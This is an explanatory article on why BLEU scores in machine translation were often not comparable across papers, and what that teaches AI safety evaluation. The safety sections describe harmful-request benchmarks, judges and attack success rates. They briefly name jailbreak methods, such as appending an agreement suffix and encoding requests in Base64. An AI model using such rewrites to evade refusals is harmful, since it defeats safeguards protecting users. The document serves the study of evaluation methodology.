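# Non-comparable BLEU scores in machine translation and what they teach AI safety evaluation

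## How a translation score and a safety score are computed

Developers of machine translation software need to know whether a new system beats an old one, but paying bilingual readers to grade thousands of sentences after every change is slow and expensive. Since the early 2000s they have relied on automatic scores, above all BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy). BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a translation shares more short word sequences with a human translation of the same text. Researchers who test the safety of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also need inexpensive scores. They send a model a list of harmful requests and report the percentage of responses that a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another model.

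For years, machine translation papers compared BLEU scores that had been computed in different and often unreported ways. In 2018 the field gained a standard scoring program, sacreBLEU, which prints a short record of the settings used for each score. Do the percentages in AI safety evaluation depend on similar unreported choices, and how much do those choices change the results? Which of the remedies that translation researchers adopted would also work for safety evaluation?

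### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM described BLEU in *Bleu*, a research report dated 17 September 2001. Most later papers cite the version published at a computational linguistics conference in 2002. The premise is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation.

The calculation needs the system output, which is the software's translation of a set of source sentences, and the reference, which is a human translation of the same sentences. Most test sets supply one reference for each sentence, but some supply several.

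First a program cuts the output and the reference into tokens, the units that it will count. Tokens are words, punctuation marks and sometimes parts of words. Post (2018) points out in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that both texts always go through this step, called tokenization, whether the user's own software or the scoring program does it. Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday." and the output is "The committee will publish the report Friday." If the full stop counts as a separate token, the reference has nine tokens and the output has eight.

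Next the program lists the n-grams of the output, that is, every run of n consecutive tokens, for n from 1 to 4. It then counts how many of them also occur in the reference. The share that does is the n-gram precision. For the example, ignoring capital letters, the counts are:

| n | n-grams in the output | matches in the reference | precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
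| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.200 |

The first row has seven matches instead of eight because of a rule called clipping. The output contains "the" twice and the reference only once, so only one of the two counts. Papineni and colleagues illustrated the need for this rule with an output that repeats "the" seven times. Its single-word precision against the reference "The cat is on the mat" would be perfect without clipping, but is two sevenths with it because the reference contains "the" only twice.

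In symbols, the clipped precision for n-grams of length n is

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{u}\min\bigl(h_s(u),\,m_s(u)\bigr)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{u}h_s(u)}$$

Here s runs over the sentences of the test set, and u runs over the distinct n-grams in the output for sentence s. h_s(u) is the number of times u occurs in that output, and m_s(u) is the number of times it occurs in the reference (with several references, the highest count in any one of them). Both sums run over the whole test set before the division, so BLEU is a score for a body of text, not an average of sentence scores.

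The final score combines the four precisions with a correction for length:

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot BP\cdot\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\Bigr),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. It is low unless all four are reasonably high, and it is zero if any of them is zero. BP is the brevity penalty, c is the number of tokens in the output, and r is the number in the reference. When each sentence has several references, r is usually calculated by taking the length of the reference closest in length to each output sentence and summing these lengths.

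BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision doesn't account for words the output leaves out. An output that stopped after "The committee will publish" would have a precision of 1 at all four lengths, but it has only four tokens to the reference's nine, so the penalty lowers its score to 28.7. For the eight-token output, the geometric mean is 0.427 and the penalty is 0.882, which gives a BLEU score of 37.7. If the full stops stay attached to "Friday" in both texts, the same pair of sentences scores 39.4.

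Besides tokenization, Post lists four other settings in the calculation: the number of references, how the length penalty is computed when there are several references, the maximum n-gram length, and smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small values so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero. Once all of these are fixed, anyone who has the two files can compute the same score.

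### A safety evaluation

A safety evaluation starts with a set of requests that a model should refuse or deflect. *HarmBench*, a public collection by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), contains 510 such "behaviors", of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. They range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to misinformation and the copying of copyrighted works. The team wrote them using the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies as a guide.

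The evaluator can send the requests unchanged or apply an attack first. Attacks on a model's refusals are often called jailbreaks, and they typically rewrite the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: adding a suffix that tells the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, and converting the request into Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Researchers call the wider practice of deliberately provoking failures red teaming.

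The requests then go to the target model, the model under test, which runs with particular settings. A system prompt gives it standing instructions before the user's message arrives. A chat template adds fixed markers that separate instructions, user text and the model's earlier replies. The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is; at zero, the model always picks the most probable one. An output limit cuts the response off after a set number of tokens. There may also be safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous responses before they reach the user, and the evaluator has to decide whether to leave them on. OpenAI says in its August 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 that it runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards in order to test the model's underlying behaviour.

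The evaluator collects one or more responses to each request and passes them to a judge, a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe the common kinds of judge. The crudest checks for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if the response contains none of them. Other evaluators use a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or give a general-purpose language model written instructions (the judge prompt) and ask it for a verdict. Some studies use human annotators. BLEU compares output with a human translation, but a judge usually has no reference answer, only a criterion of harm that may never have been written down.

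The last step is to calculate the harmful-response rate, the percentage of test requests whose response the judge marks harmful. If the judge marks 30 of 400 responses harmful, the rate is 7.5%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes this rate as the headline metric of a typical safety benchmark. Developers often publish its complement instead. OpenAI uses a metric named "not_unsafe", the share of responses free of output that its policies disallow, and Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 uses "harmless response rates". Higher is better for both of these metrics, whereas most research papers report a rate for which lower is better.

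The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves, according to the judge. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single behaviour as

$$\text{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\bigl(f_T(x_i),\,y\bigr)$$

where y is the behaviour that the attacker wants, g the attack method, and x_1 to x_N the test cases that the method produces for it. The target model is f, and f_T(x_i) is its response to test case i, with T the number of tokens that it generates. The judge is c, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. (This c has nothing to do with the output length c in the BLEU formula.) Two of the evaluator's choices, the judge and the length of the response, thus stand in the formula itself. The system prompt does not appear, and neither does the temperature, because the definition assumes that the model always picks the most probable token.

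The formula counts test cases, and Wan and colleagues likewise define the rate as a proportion of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the rate's name is misleading, because most published figures give the fraction of goals an attacker reached, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal.

Evaluators usually run these steps with a harness rather than by hand. A harness is software that sends the test items to the model, collects the responses and scores them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which is widely available, follows these steps closely. A dataset holds the prompts together with target answers or grading guidance. "Solvers" call the model and collect its output, sometimes after reworking the prompt or over several turns of conversation. "Scorers" then grade the result by comparing text or by using another model as the grader.

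### Reproducible, comparable, valid

Three properties of a score are easily confused. One is reproducibility, which means that the same run gives the same number again. For example, the same version of a BLEU program prints 37.7 both times when it is run twice on the same two files. Safety scores are not automatically reproducible, even at temperature zero. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that responses still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider's servers process requests in batches. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

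Two scores are comparable if their difference reflects the systems tested and not how the scores were computed. Suppose one laboratory cuts off every response after 100 tokens and another after 500. Each may reproduce its own scores exactly, but part of any gap between their models' scores will come from the different cut-offs.

A score is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd counterexample, a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. The rule is precise enough that any two laboratories could apply it to any two models and get comparable percentages, but those percentages would not measure safety.

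Post could keep comparability separate from validity. He grants that BLEU has many weaknesses as a stand-in for human judgements of quality, but asks only whether two papers' scores can be compared. This separation is harder to maintain when the judge is a model or a classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A judge may misclassify one model's roundabout refusals as compliance but classify another model's blunt refusals correctly. The first model will then look more dangerous even if both behave equally well, although the evaluator used the same judge with the same instructions for both.

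In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, named validity, transparency and reproducibility as separate aims and described consistent practices to support them as "only beginning to emerge".

### Scoring a text and producing it

The BLEU scoring program reads a finished text file of translations and never calls the translation system. The score also assesses the settings that the system's builders chose, since a team that finds a better way of generating sentences has built a better translator.

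A safety evaluation also produces the text it scores. The evaluator, who is often not the developer, chooses a system prompt, a temperature, an output limit and perhaps an attack, and each choice can change the responses before the judge scores them. Two laboratories may therefore use the same requests, model and judge and still score different texts. A standard scoring program would hold only the last stage of a safety evaluation constant, whereas for BLEU it holds everything constant except the output file, provided it also supplies the reference.

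The Network makes the same distinction between generating outputs and evaluating them. It holds that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings can differ. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best has to adapt them to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. The document mainly covers capability tests and excludes red teaming, but the problem it describes is at least as hard in safety work, because attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Sending every model identical prompts makes the comparison more even, but it may understate the danger from whichever model those prompts suit least.

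## How tokenization and other hidden settings made BLEU scores incomparable

Even for identical translations, researchers got different BLEU scores, mostly because their programs cut the text into tokens differently. Take the reference "He bought a state-of-the-art camera." and the output "He has a state-of-the-art camera." The two differ in one word. Whether "state-of-the-art" counts as one token or as seven changes all four precisions:

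| n | hyphenated word kept whole | hyphens split off as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 11/12 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 9/11 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 8/10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| BLEU | 53.7 | 82.7 |

Output and reference have the same length under either rule, so the brevity penalty is 1. The wrong word causes the same number of n-gram mismatches in both columns: one token, two pairs, two runs of three and two runs of four. But splitting the compound adds six tokens, all of which match, so the mismatches make up a smaller share of the n-grams.

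Both rules appear in *mteval v13a*, the official scoring script of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event at which teams translate a shared test set. The script is descended from one that Papineni wrote in 2001, and the comments at its top list the changes in each version. Version 12 split off any punctuation mark that was not between two digits. Version 13 returned to an older rule, which splits off a hyphen only when it follows a digit, and kept the version 12 rule as an option called international tokenization. Upgrading from version 12 to version 13 with the default settings would have lowered the camera sentence's score from 82.7 to 53.7.

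A single sentence exaggerates the effect, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set and few sentences consist largely of one correctly translated compound. Suppose the camera sentence is one of 100, and the other 99 have twenty tokens each and no hyphens. In those 99, the system matches 60% of single tokens, 35% of pairs, 22% of runs of three and 14% of runs of four. With no brevity penalty, the set scores 28.4 when the compound is kept whole and 28.7 when its hyphens are split off, a gap of 0.3 points compared with 29 for the camera sentence alone.

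The gaps are similar in size on real test sets. Martin Popel, a translation researcher at Charles University in Prague, posted examples in kpu's GitHub thread *Deprecation notice for get_ende_bleu.sh* (2020). Switching from the default rule to international tokenization raised an English-German score from 26.25 to 26.59 on the 2013 WMT test set and from 27.52 to 28.33 on the 2014 one. These increases of 0.3 and 0.8 also include the effect of splitting off other punctuation and symbols.

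### Post's measurements

Post measured the effect of several common schemes on the output of one WMT 2017 system, "online-B". He covered twelve translation directions, pairing English with Czech, German, Finnish, Latvian, Russian and Turkish in both directions. For each direction, he prepared the same translations and their reference in four ways and scored each version.

The scheme he calls "basic" runs both texts through the tokenizer of Moses, an open-source translation toolkit, before scoring. The "split" scheme adds a step that breaks up compounds, so "rich-text" becomes "rich text". Under this rule the camera sentence would have nine tokens and a third score, 75.1.

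Another scheme masks unknown words. Many neural systems of the time had a fixed vocabulary and replaced all other words with a placeholder, "UNK". Post applied this replacement to both the output and the reference, masking every word that occurred fewer than two times in the training data. Different rare words therefore become the same token. If the reference has "Mr Hackenberg" and the output has "Mr Hagenbach", both surnames may become UNK and count as a match. The last scheme is metric-internal tokenization, in which the user supplies ordinary text and mteval v13a does all the tokenization.

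Five of the twelve directions show the pattern. The range leaves out masking, as Post's own calculation does. He treats masking as a mistake that researchers could easily make, not as an accepted practice.

| direction | basic | compound splitting | unknown-word masking | metric-internal | range without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 1.8 |
| Russian to English | 36.4 | 36.7 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 0.5 |
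| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| English to Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| English to Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 0.6 |

The range varies from 0.5 to 1.8 points across the twelve directions and averages about 1.0. Post notes that differences this large often exceed the improvement researchers report for a new method. A reader who saw 31.2 in one paper and 33.0 in another would normally conclude that the second system was better, but here both scores are for the same translations.

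No fixed correction would convert one kind of score into another. Metric-internal tokenization gave higher scores than the basic scheme for all six directions into English and for translation into German, Latvian and Turkish, but lower scores for translation into Czech, Finnish and Russian.

Masking can distort scores even more. It raised the English-Finnish score by 3.2 points over the basic scheme, probably because Finnish words take many endings, which makes many individual forms rare. Post suspected that some earlier teams had masked their references without realising what this did to the score. He had made a related mistake himself when an early version of his research software preprocessed the reference, which shifted his scores by half a point. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating generated text, guards against the problem by never counting an n-gram that contains the placeholder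 as a match.

### Letter case, references and test sets

Post found that the treatment of capital letters had the largest effect. Converting both texts to lower case raises scores because "The" at the start of a sentence then matches "the" in the middle of one. With basic tokenization, this added between 0.8 and 1.3 points for every language pair translated into English. Changing the tokenization as well widened the difference. The German-English output scored 31.2 with basic tokenization and capitals intact, and 34.2 with metric-internal tokenization in lower case.

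Researchers knew that case affects BLEU scores, but many did not state whether their scores were case-sensitive. By default, mteval v13a converts text to lower case, while Moses' *multi-bleu-detok.perl*, which otherwise applies the same tokenization, preserves capitals.

The number of references affects BLEU scores because an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. WMT 2017 supplied two references for English-Finnish, and Post scored the online-B output at 22.04 with one and 25.25 with both. Older Arabic-English and Chinese-English test sets from NIST had four references each, and published scores on them reached the high 40s and later the low 50s. Someone using BLEU to roughly compare how well machines translate different languages could easily conclude from those scores that Arabic was easy to translate.

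The length penalty can also be calculated in more than one way when there are several reference translations. If an output sentence has ten tokens and its two references have eight and eleven, a program may use the reference length closest to ten or the shortest one. For that sentence alone, the closest length gives a penalty factor of 0.905 and the shortest gives no penalty. The official script changed its default from shortest to closest in version 13 and kept the old behaviour as an option.

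Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. For years researchers reported English-German results on the WMT 2014 test set, which existed in two versions. During the competition, the organisers found problems and removed about a tenth of the sentences, leaving 2,737. They later corrected the problems and released a version with 3,004. Post found that many researchers did not know about the two versions and did not specify which they had used. The same scoring program would produce different scores on the two versions because they contain different sentences.

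### "Tokenized" and "detokenized" BLEU

Papers often describe a BLEU score as tokenized or detokenized. The terms are misleading, since every BLEU program counts tokens. They differ in whether the researchers or the scoring program controls how the reference is tokenized. For a tokenized score, the researchers split the output and the reference into tokens with software of their choice before scoring. For a detokenized score, they join the system's tokens back into ordinary text, and the scoring program tokenizes both texts by its own rules.

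The standard script for tokenized scores was multi-bleu.perl, part of Moses, which counts whatever the user has separated with spaces as a token. The standard script for detokenized scores, mteval v13a, was less convenient because users had to wrap their files in XML. The script multi-bleu-detok.perl removed that obstacle by applying mteval's rules to plain text, although users still had to supply the reference file. A developer later added a warning that multi-bleu.perl prints with the score. It advises against publishing the result because the user's tokenizer is "unlikely to be reproducible from your paper or consistent across research groups", but it allows the script for internal purposes. A team that scores all its own systems with one tokenizer can compare them with each other, but a rival's score copied from another paper may not be comparable.

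Copying a published BLEU score could have reversed the conclusion of one early comparison. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) compared their neural network with the best English-French system from WMT 2014. The competition's website listed that system's BLEU score as 35.8. When they downloaded its output and ran multi-bleu.perl on tokenized text, as earlier neural translation papers had done, they got 37.0. Their own best score was 36.5, from a setup in which the network re-ranked another system's candidate translations. That was 0.7 points above the website's figure but 0.5 below the score computed the same way, and they reported that they were behind. They mention in a footnote that BLEU has several variants and that "each variant is defined with a perl script".

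A few weeks later Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, did overtake that system, and gave both kinds of score:

| system | tokenized | detokenized | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| best WMT 2014 system | 37.0 | 35.8 | 1.2 |
| new neural system | 37.5 | 36.6 | 0.9 |

The new system wins under either method, but its lead is 0.5 points in one column and 0.8 in the other. Changing the method lowered the two systems' scores by different amounts, although they translated the same sentences into the same language. This adds to Post's evidence, which came from a single system and so could not show whether a change of tokenization affects competing systems equally. Anyone who compared the new system's detokenized 36.6 with the old one's tokenized 37.0 would have wrongly concluded that the new system, a neural network, was worse.

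Some numbers called BLEU were further from the standard. Popel and Bojar (2018), in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, examined Tensor2Tensor, a Google toolkit for training the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. During training, the toolkit displayed a quick estimate called "approx-bleu", computed on subwords, the fragments of words that the model uses internally. The estimate was usually 1.2 to 1.8 times the real score, so a system with a BLEU of 25 could appear to score anywhere from 30 to 45. The toolkit also derived its subwords from the training data, so two teams with different data would have counted different units in the same translation. Popel and Bojar advised against using the estimate in publications and wrote a replacement script that computes ordinary BLEU.

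Metric-internal tokenization prevents these differences, but it can be wrong for the material. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*". The standard rules split off the asterisk as a separate token. Four of the output's seven glosses occur in the reference, but once the asterisks are separate, seven of eleven tokens match, and BLEU rises from 10.18 to 25.61. This too is a single short sentence, so the effect would be smaller over a test set. The paper recommends switching the tokenizer off for glosses, which is sensible only if every team working on glosses does the same.

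### Missing details

Readers could at least have recomputed comparable numbers if researchers had fully described their scoring. To check whether they had, Post tried to determine the configuration used in each of seven widely cited papers.

| paper, as Post cites it | configuration |
|---|---|
| Chiang (2005) | metric-internal, lower case |
| Bahdanau et al. (2014) | unclear |
| Luong et al. (2015) | user-supplied or metric-internal, unclear |
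| Jean et al. (2015) | user-supplied |
| Wu et al. (2016) | user-supplied, case unclear |
| Vaswani et al. (2017) | user-supplied, case unclear |
| Gehring et al. (2017) | both |

Post could not determine the configuration for four of the seven papers. Seven papers are too few to estimate how common the problem was, and his entry for the preprint by Luong and colleagues looks too severe. The preprint has a short section on BLEU scores where they name the scripts and explain that they report both kinds of score. But Post's complaint is partly that such details are hard to find, because a reader has to search the experiments section, the footnotes and sometimes a website. He learned of one team's compound splitting from the project's web page, because the paper did not mention it.

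Wu and colleagues only partly described how they computed BLEU in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They wrote that they had computed tokenized BLEU with the Moses script to be comparable with earlier work. That identifies the program and who did the tokenization, but not whether they kept capital letters. By Post's measurements, case alone can change a score by about a point.

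Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, and many later teams wanted to compare their systems with its English-German score. In a 2018 GitHub exchange republished by Lightrun, one user reported that their Transformer scored 26.39, while the paper gave 27.3. Myle Ott replied that the last step in reproducing the published result was to split compound words, which he called "somewhat hacky". Popel got further with the help of Łukasz Kaiser, one of the paper's authors. The script get_ende_bleu.sh contained most of the processing, but users also had to convert the quotation marks in the reference file by hand, and Popel knew of no Moses script that did this in the required way.

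Popel's figures for the WMT 2014 test set show how the adjustments add up. The standard setting gives 27.52 and international tokenization gives 28.33. Also converting the text to lower case gives 28.85, and the Google script with the edited reference gives 29.02, which is 1.5 points above the standard setting. In July 2020 the GitHub user kpu proposed adding a notice warning people not to use the script, because it spread a non-standard way of computing BLEU. By then the script could not be used even for comparisons with older results, since most of their authors had not documented which script they used. The proposal was still open when Google archived the project in July 2023.

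Such gaps made later comparisons harder. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) compared a modified Transformer with published results on five language pairs. For four of them, the researchers could not use multi-bleu.perl because the earlier team's public code did not include its tokenization, so they used detokenized scores instead. For the fifth pair, English-Vietnamese, the best score they could obtain for the earlier model was 32.48, below the published 32.79, and they used the published figure in their results table.

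The back-translation method, which trains a translator partly on machine-made source sentences, supplied another much-quoted record. The abstract of *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) reports 35 BLEU on the WMT 2014 English-German test set, and the introduction puts this 1.7 points ahead of the commercial system DeepL. The 35 is a tokenized score, and HyperAI's page on the paper lists 33.8 for the same system under sacreBLEU, Post's standard program. The 1.7-point lead therefore depends heavily on whether DeepL's score was also tokenized. The paper also reports detokenized results, which later readers can use for comparison.

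A complete description can be long. The appendix to *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) specifies seven procedures for ten languages, including separate segmentation tools for Japanese, Korean and Burmese and a special normalization for Romanian, with a default for all the others. A reader who wants to reproduce the scores has to install these tools, and may still get different scores if the tools' behaviour has changed since.

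### BLEU scores for code comments

Settings varied even more outside translation. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), a practical guide, notes that researchers in summarization and text generation also vary the maximum n-gram length. Stopping at pairs of tokens would by itself raise the camera sentence's score from 53.7 to 70.7.

Software researchers began to treat writing comments, the short explanations that accompany program code, as translation from a programming language into English, and adopted BLEU to score the results. In *Code to Comment "Translation"*, Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) found that almost every dataset came with its own version of the metric.

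Programs differed in whether they pooled their counts over the test set, as Papineni and colleagues proposed, or scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. The two methods can give different scores even for two sentences. The earlier example about the committee's report scored 37.7, and the camera sentence scores 53.7 with its compound kept whole. Averaging these scores gives 45.7, while pooling the counts gives 44.0. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez argue in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* that averaging agrees better with human assessments of translation. Even if they are right, pooled and averaged scores are not directly comparable.

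Averaging also makes smoothing important, because a single short sentence often has no matching run of four tokens, while a whole test set nearly always has some. Programs smooth the counts differently.

To measure the combined effect, Gros and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of comments from Java code. The two comments in a pair described different methods (named blocks of code) within the same class, and the team treated one as the output and the other as the reference. They then scored the same pairs with seven implementations:

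| implementation | how it combines sentences | smoothing | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-FC | pools counts | none | 24.81 |
| SacreBLEU | pools counts | exponential | 24.81 |
| BLEU-Moses | pools counts | none | 24.6 |
| BLEU-DC | averages scores | only where a count is zero | 23.5 |
| BLEU-ncs | averages scores | adds one at every length | 21.49 |
| BLEU-CN | averages scores | adds one from pairs upwards | 21.34 |
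| BLEU-M2 | averages scores | adds one, in a similar way | 21.22 |

The three programs that pool their counts agree to within about 0.2 points, and the three that average with add-one smoothing agree to within 0.3. The two groups differ by more than three points. The published scores of three competing systems on FunCom2, a popular dataset, ranged only from 18.7 to 19.9. If their developers had used different implementations, the choice of program could have affected the scores more than any difference between the systems.

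Tokenization adds a further difference, because program code is full of punctuation that can be split in different ways. Gros and colleagues compare "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If the text is split only at spaces, the longest sequence the phrases share is one pair of tokens. If each bracket is a separate token, they share three pairs, two sequences of three tokens and one of four. This change raises the score by more than 15 points under BLEU-M2 and by nearly 40 under BLEU-DC, so the effect of tokenization can depend on the BLEU variant.

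The datasets had the same problem as the WMT 2014 test set, on a larger scale. Several existed in two or more versions under one name, filtered differently or split differently into training and test data. Gros and colleagues suggest that this happened because researchers can easily collect code and comments from public repositories and, as experts in the material, may be more willing to apply their own preprocessing. In translation, the WMT competition, whose organisers hold back the test data and arrange human evaluation, helped keep at least some of the research consistent.

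## SacreBLEU: standard code, a reporting signature and how far they were adopted

The organisers of WMT scored every entry with one script, so scores within the competition were comparable. To make scores comparable across papers too, Post proposed that researchers publish only BLEU scores computed by a program that tokenizes the reference itself, and that they state the remaining settings. He also released sacreBLEU, a Python program that does the tokenizing and prints the settings.

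### How the program works

The older scripts all required users to do some of the work, at least handling the reference file. MultEval, another evaluation package, even recommended that users tokenize the reference themselves.

With sacreBLEU, the user enters the name of a test set and a translation direction, such as WMT 2017 and English-German. The program downloads the test set and outputs the source sentences. The user runs them through a translation system, joins the output tokens back into ordinary text and gives that text to sacreBLEU. The program tokenizes both the text and the reference by its own rules and prints the score.

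Teams can still split text into whatever units suit their systems, but they must rejoin those units before scoring, so the units no longer affect how the program counts.

SacreBLEU also stores the reference translations, so users do not need to open them. Post describes this as a protective layer between the references and the user. It prevents accidents such as masking the references' rare words or running them through the same preparation steps as the training data. Storing the references also makes clear which test set a score refers to. For the WMT 2014 English-German test, "wmt14" selects the 2,737 sentences from the competition and "wmt14/full" selects the corrected set of 3,004.

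Post chose the tokenization rules of mteval v13a for compatibility with WMT, not because he considered them the best available. SacreBLEU produces the same values as the official script, so researchers could compare new scores with those WMT had already published. Even a better set of rules would have added another version of BLEU to those already in use.

Users can still depart from the standard procedure. The sacreBLEU documentation explains how to score against their own reference and choose another tokenizer. Early users could not turn tokenization off from the command line, but the developers "grudgingly enabled" this option in version 1.2.7, according to the changelog reproduced in *Sacrebleu*, a page about the program from the software security company Safety.

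### The precedent from parsing

Post modelled his proposal on research into parsing, the automatic analysis of a sentence into nested phrases. Researchers in that field had compared scores across papers for decades. Their metric, PARSEVAL, dates from 1991 and checks each phrase's label, first word and last word against a reference analysis. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's phrases that the parser found. The usual score, F1, combines them:

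$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference analysis of "The committee published its report" has four phrases: the whole sentence, "the committee", "published its report" and "its report". A parser that finds all except "its report" has precision of 3/3, recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 85.7%. But parse trees often have an extra root node above the sentence. If the scoring program counts that node as a phrase, precision is 4/4, recall is 4/5 and F1 rises to 88.9%.

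PARSEVAL therefore has hidden settings too. Parsing researchers dealt with them by adopting one program, evalb, with a parameter file called COLLINS.PRM. With this file, evalb ignores root nodes, punctuation and the empty nodes that stand for unspoken words. It also treats the labels for adverb phrases and particles as the same. Post credits this arrangement with almost thirty years of comparisons, though that figure is closer to the age of the metric than to that of the program. *SParseval*, a set of metrics for parsing speech, dates evalb to 1997, which made it about twenty years old when Post wrote.

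The program is still in use. AllenNLP, a later software toolkit, includes an *evalb bracketing scorer* that wraps the original code and uses the Collins file by default. According to its documentation, users may have to delete a line before the code will compile on modern machines. *A Novel Alignment-based Approach for PARSEVAL Measures* (Jo, Park and Park, 2024) still describes evalb as the field's standard tool.

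Evalb has a further safeguard that BLEU programs lack. It can score a sentence only if the parser's tokens match the reference's. If the reference splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't" but the parser has "can" and "not", the evaluation fails. A BLEU program returns a number for any two text files, however the user has prepared them. SacreBLEU checks whether the text looks already tokenized, but its "force" option lets users declare that it isn't.

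Evalb's strictness also excludes some systems, which is partly how the standard program kept scores comparable. Speech recognition software makes mistakes, so the words that reach a parser often differ from those in the reference, and PARSEVAL is then undefined. The same problem affects software that starts from raw text and finds the words and sentence boundaries itself. *SParseval* offers metrics that tolerate such mismatches, and Jo and colleagues align the two texts before comparing the phrases.

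### Reading a signature

The example signature in Post's paper begins with `BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1+s.exp` and continues with three more fields, for the test set, the tokenization rules and the program's version.

The format has since changed. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports its BLEU settings with these fields:

`nrefs:1 case:mixed eff:no tok:13a smooth:exp version:2.5.1`

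| 2018 field | meaning | current field |
|---|---|---|
| c.mixed | capital letters count | case:mixed |
| l.en-de | translation from English to German | – |
| #.1 | one reference per sentence | nrefs:1 |
| s.exp | exponential smoothing | smooth:exp |
| t.wmt14 | the 2,737-sentence WMT 2014 test set | – |
| tok.13a | tokenization rules of mteval v13a | tok:13a |
| v.1.2.10 | version of sacreBLEU | version:2.5.1 |
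| – | all four n-gram lengths count, even for very short texts | eff:no |

The developers changed the signature format in version 2.0.0. According to the changelog that Safety reproduces, the plus signs between fields interfered with the name of chrF++, another metric that the program computes. This metric extends chrF, which compares sequences of characters, by also comparing short word sequences.

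The modern signature omits the two fields that matter most to a reader, the test set and the languages. In the documentation's examples, the signature for a WMT 2017 English-German score includes neither. Researchers have to state both in the text of their papers, where Post had found such details hard to locate.

Other settings are fixed, so the signature has no field for them. For example, the documentation lists no command-line option for changing the maximum n-gram length. A fixed setting can still change between releases, so the signature should also include the version number.

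Readers can also use SacreBLEU's full output to check the arithmetic. For one English-German translation, the documentation shows a score of 20.8, n-gram precisions of 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%, a translation length of 62,880 tokens and a reference length of 61,287. The translation is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is the geometric mean of the four precisions.

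### What matching signatures guarantee

If two scores have the same signature, the same version of the program applied the same calculation to both. The scores are comparable only if both systems also translated the same test set and nobody altered the files before scoring. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, call any two scores with the same signature comparable.

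Their own experiment shows why the second condition matters. They prepared the outputs of two WMT 2020 systems and the references in several common ways, then scored every version with sacreBLEU.

| preparation of output and reference | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| all letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| standardized punctuation marks | 25.5 | 37.8 |
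| tokenized | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| tokenized, standardized punctuation | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| the same with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The Japanese-English score rises by 2.3 points and the Chinese-English score by 2.9, although the translations are the same in every row. Another system, NiuTrans, scored 26.6 on the Japanese test without any preparation, 1.1 points above the first row's 25.5. It would appear to be 1.2 points behind if compared with the last row's 27.8.

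A signature in the current format would not show the difference, because it records only what the program did, not what the user did beforehand. In the documentation, the signature has the same fields whether the program fetched the reference or the user supplied it. The signature is therefore reliable only when the program fetches the reference. For a private test set, readers have to trust the researchers' description.

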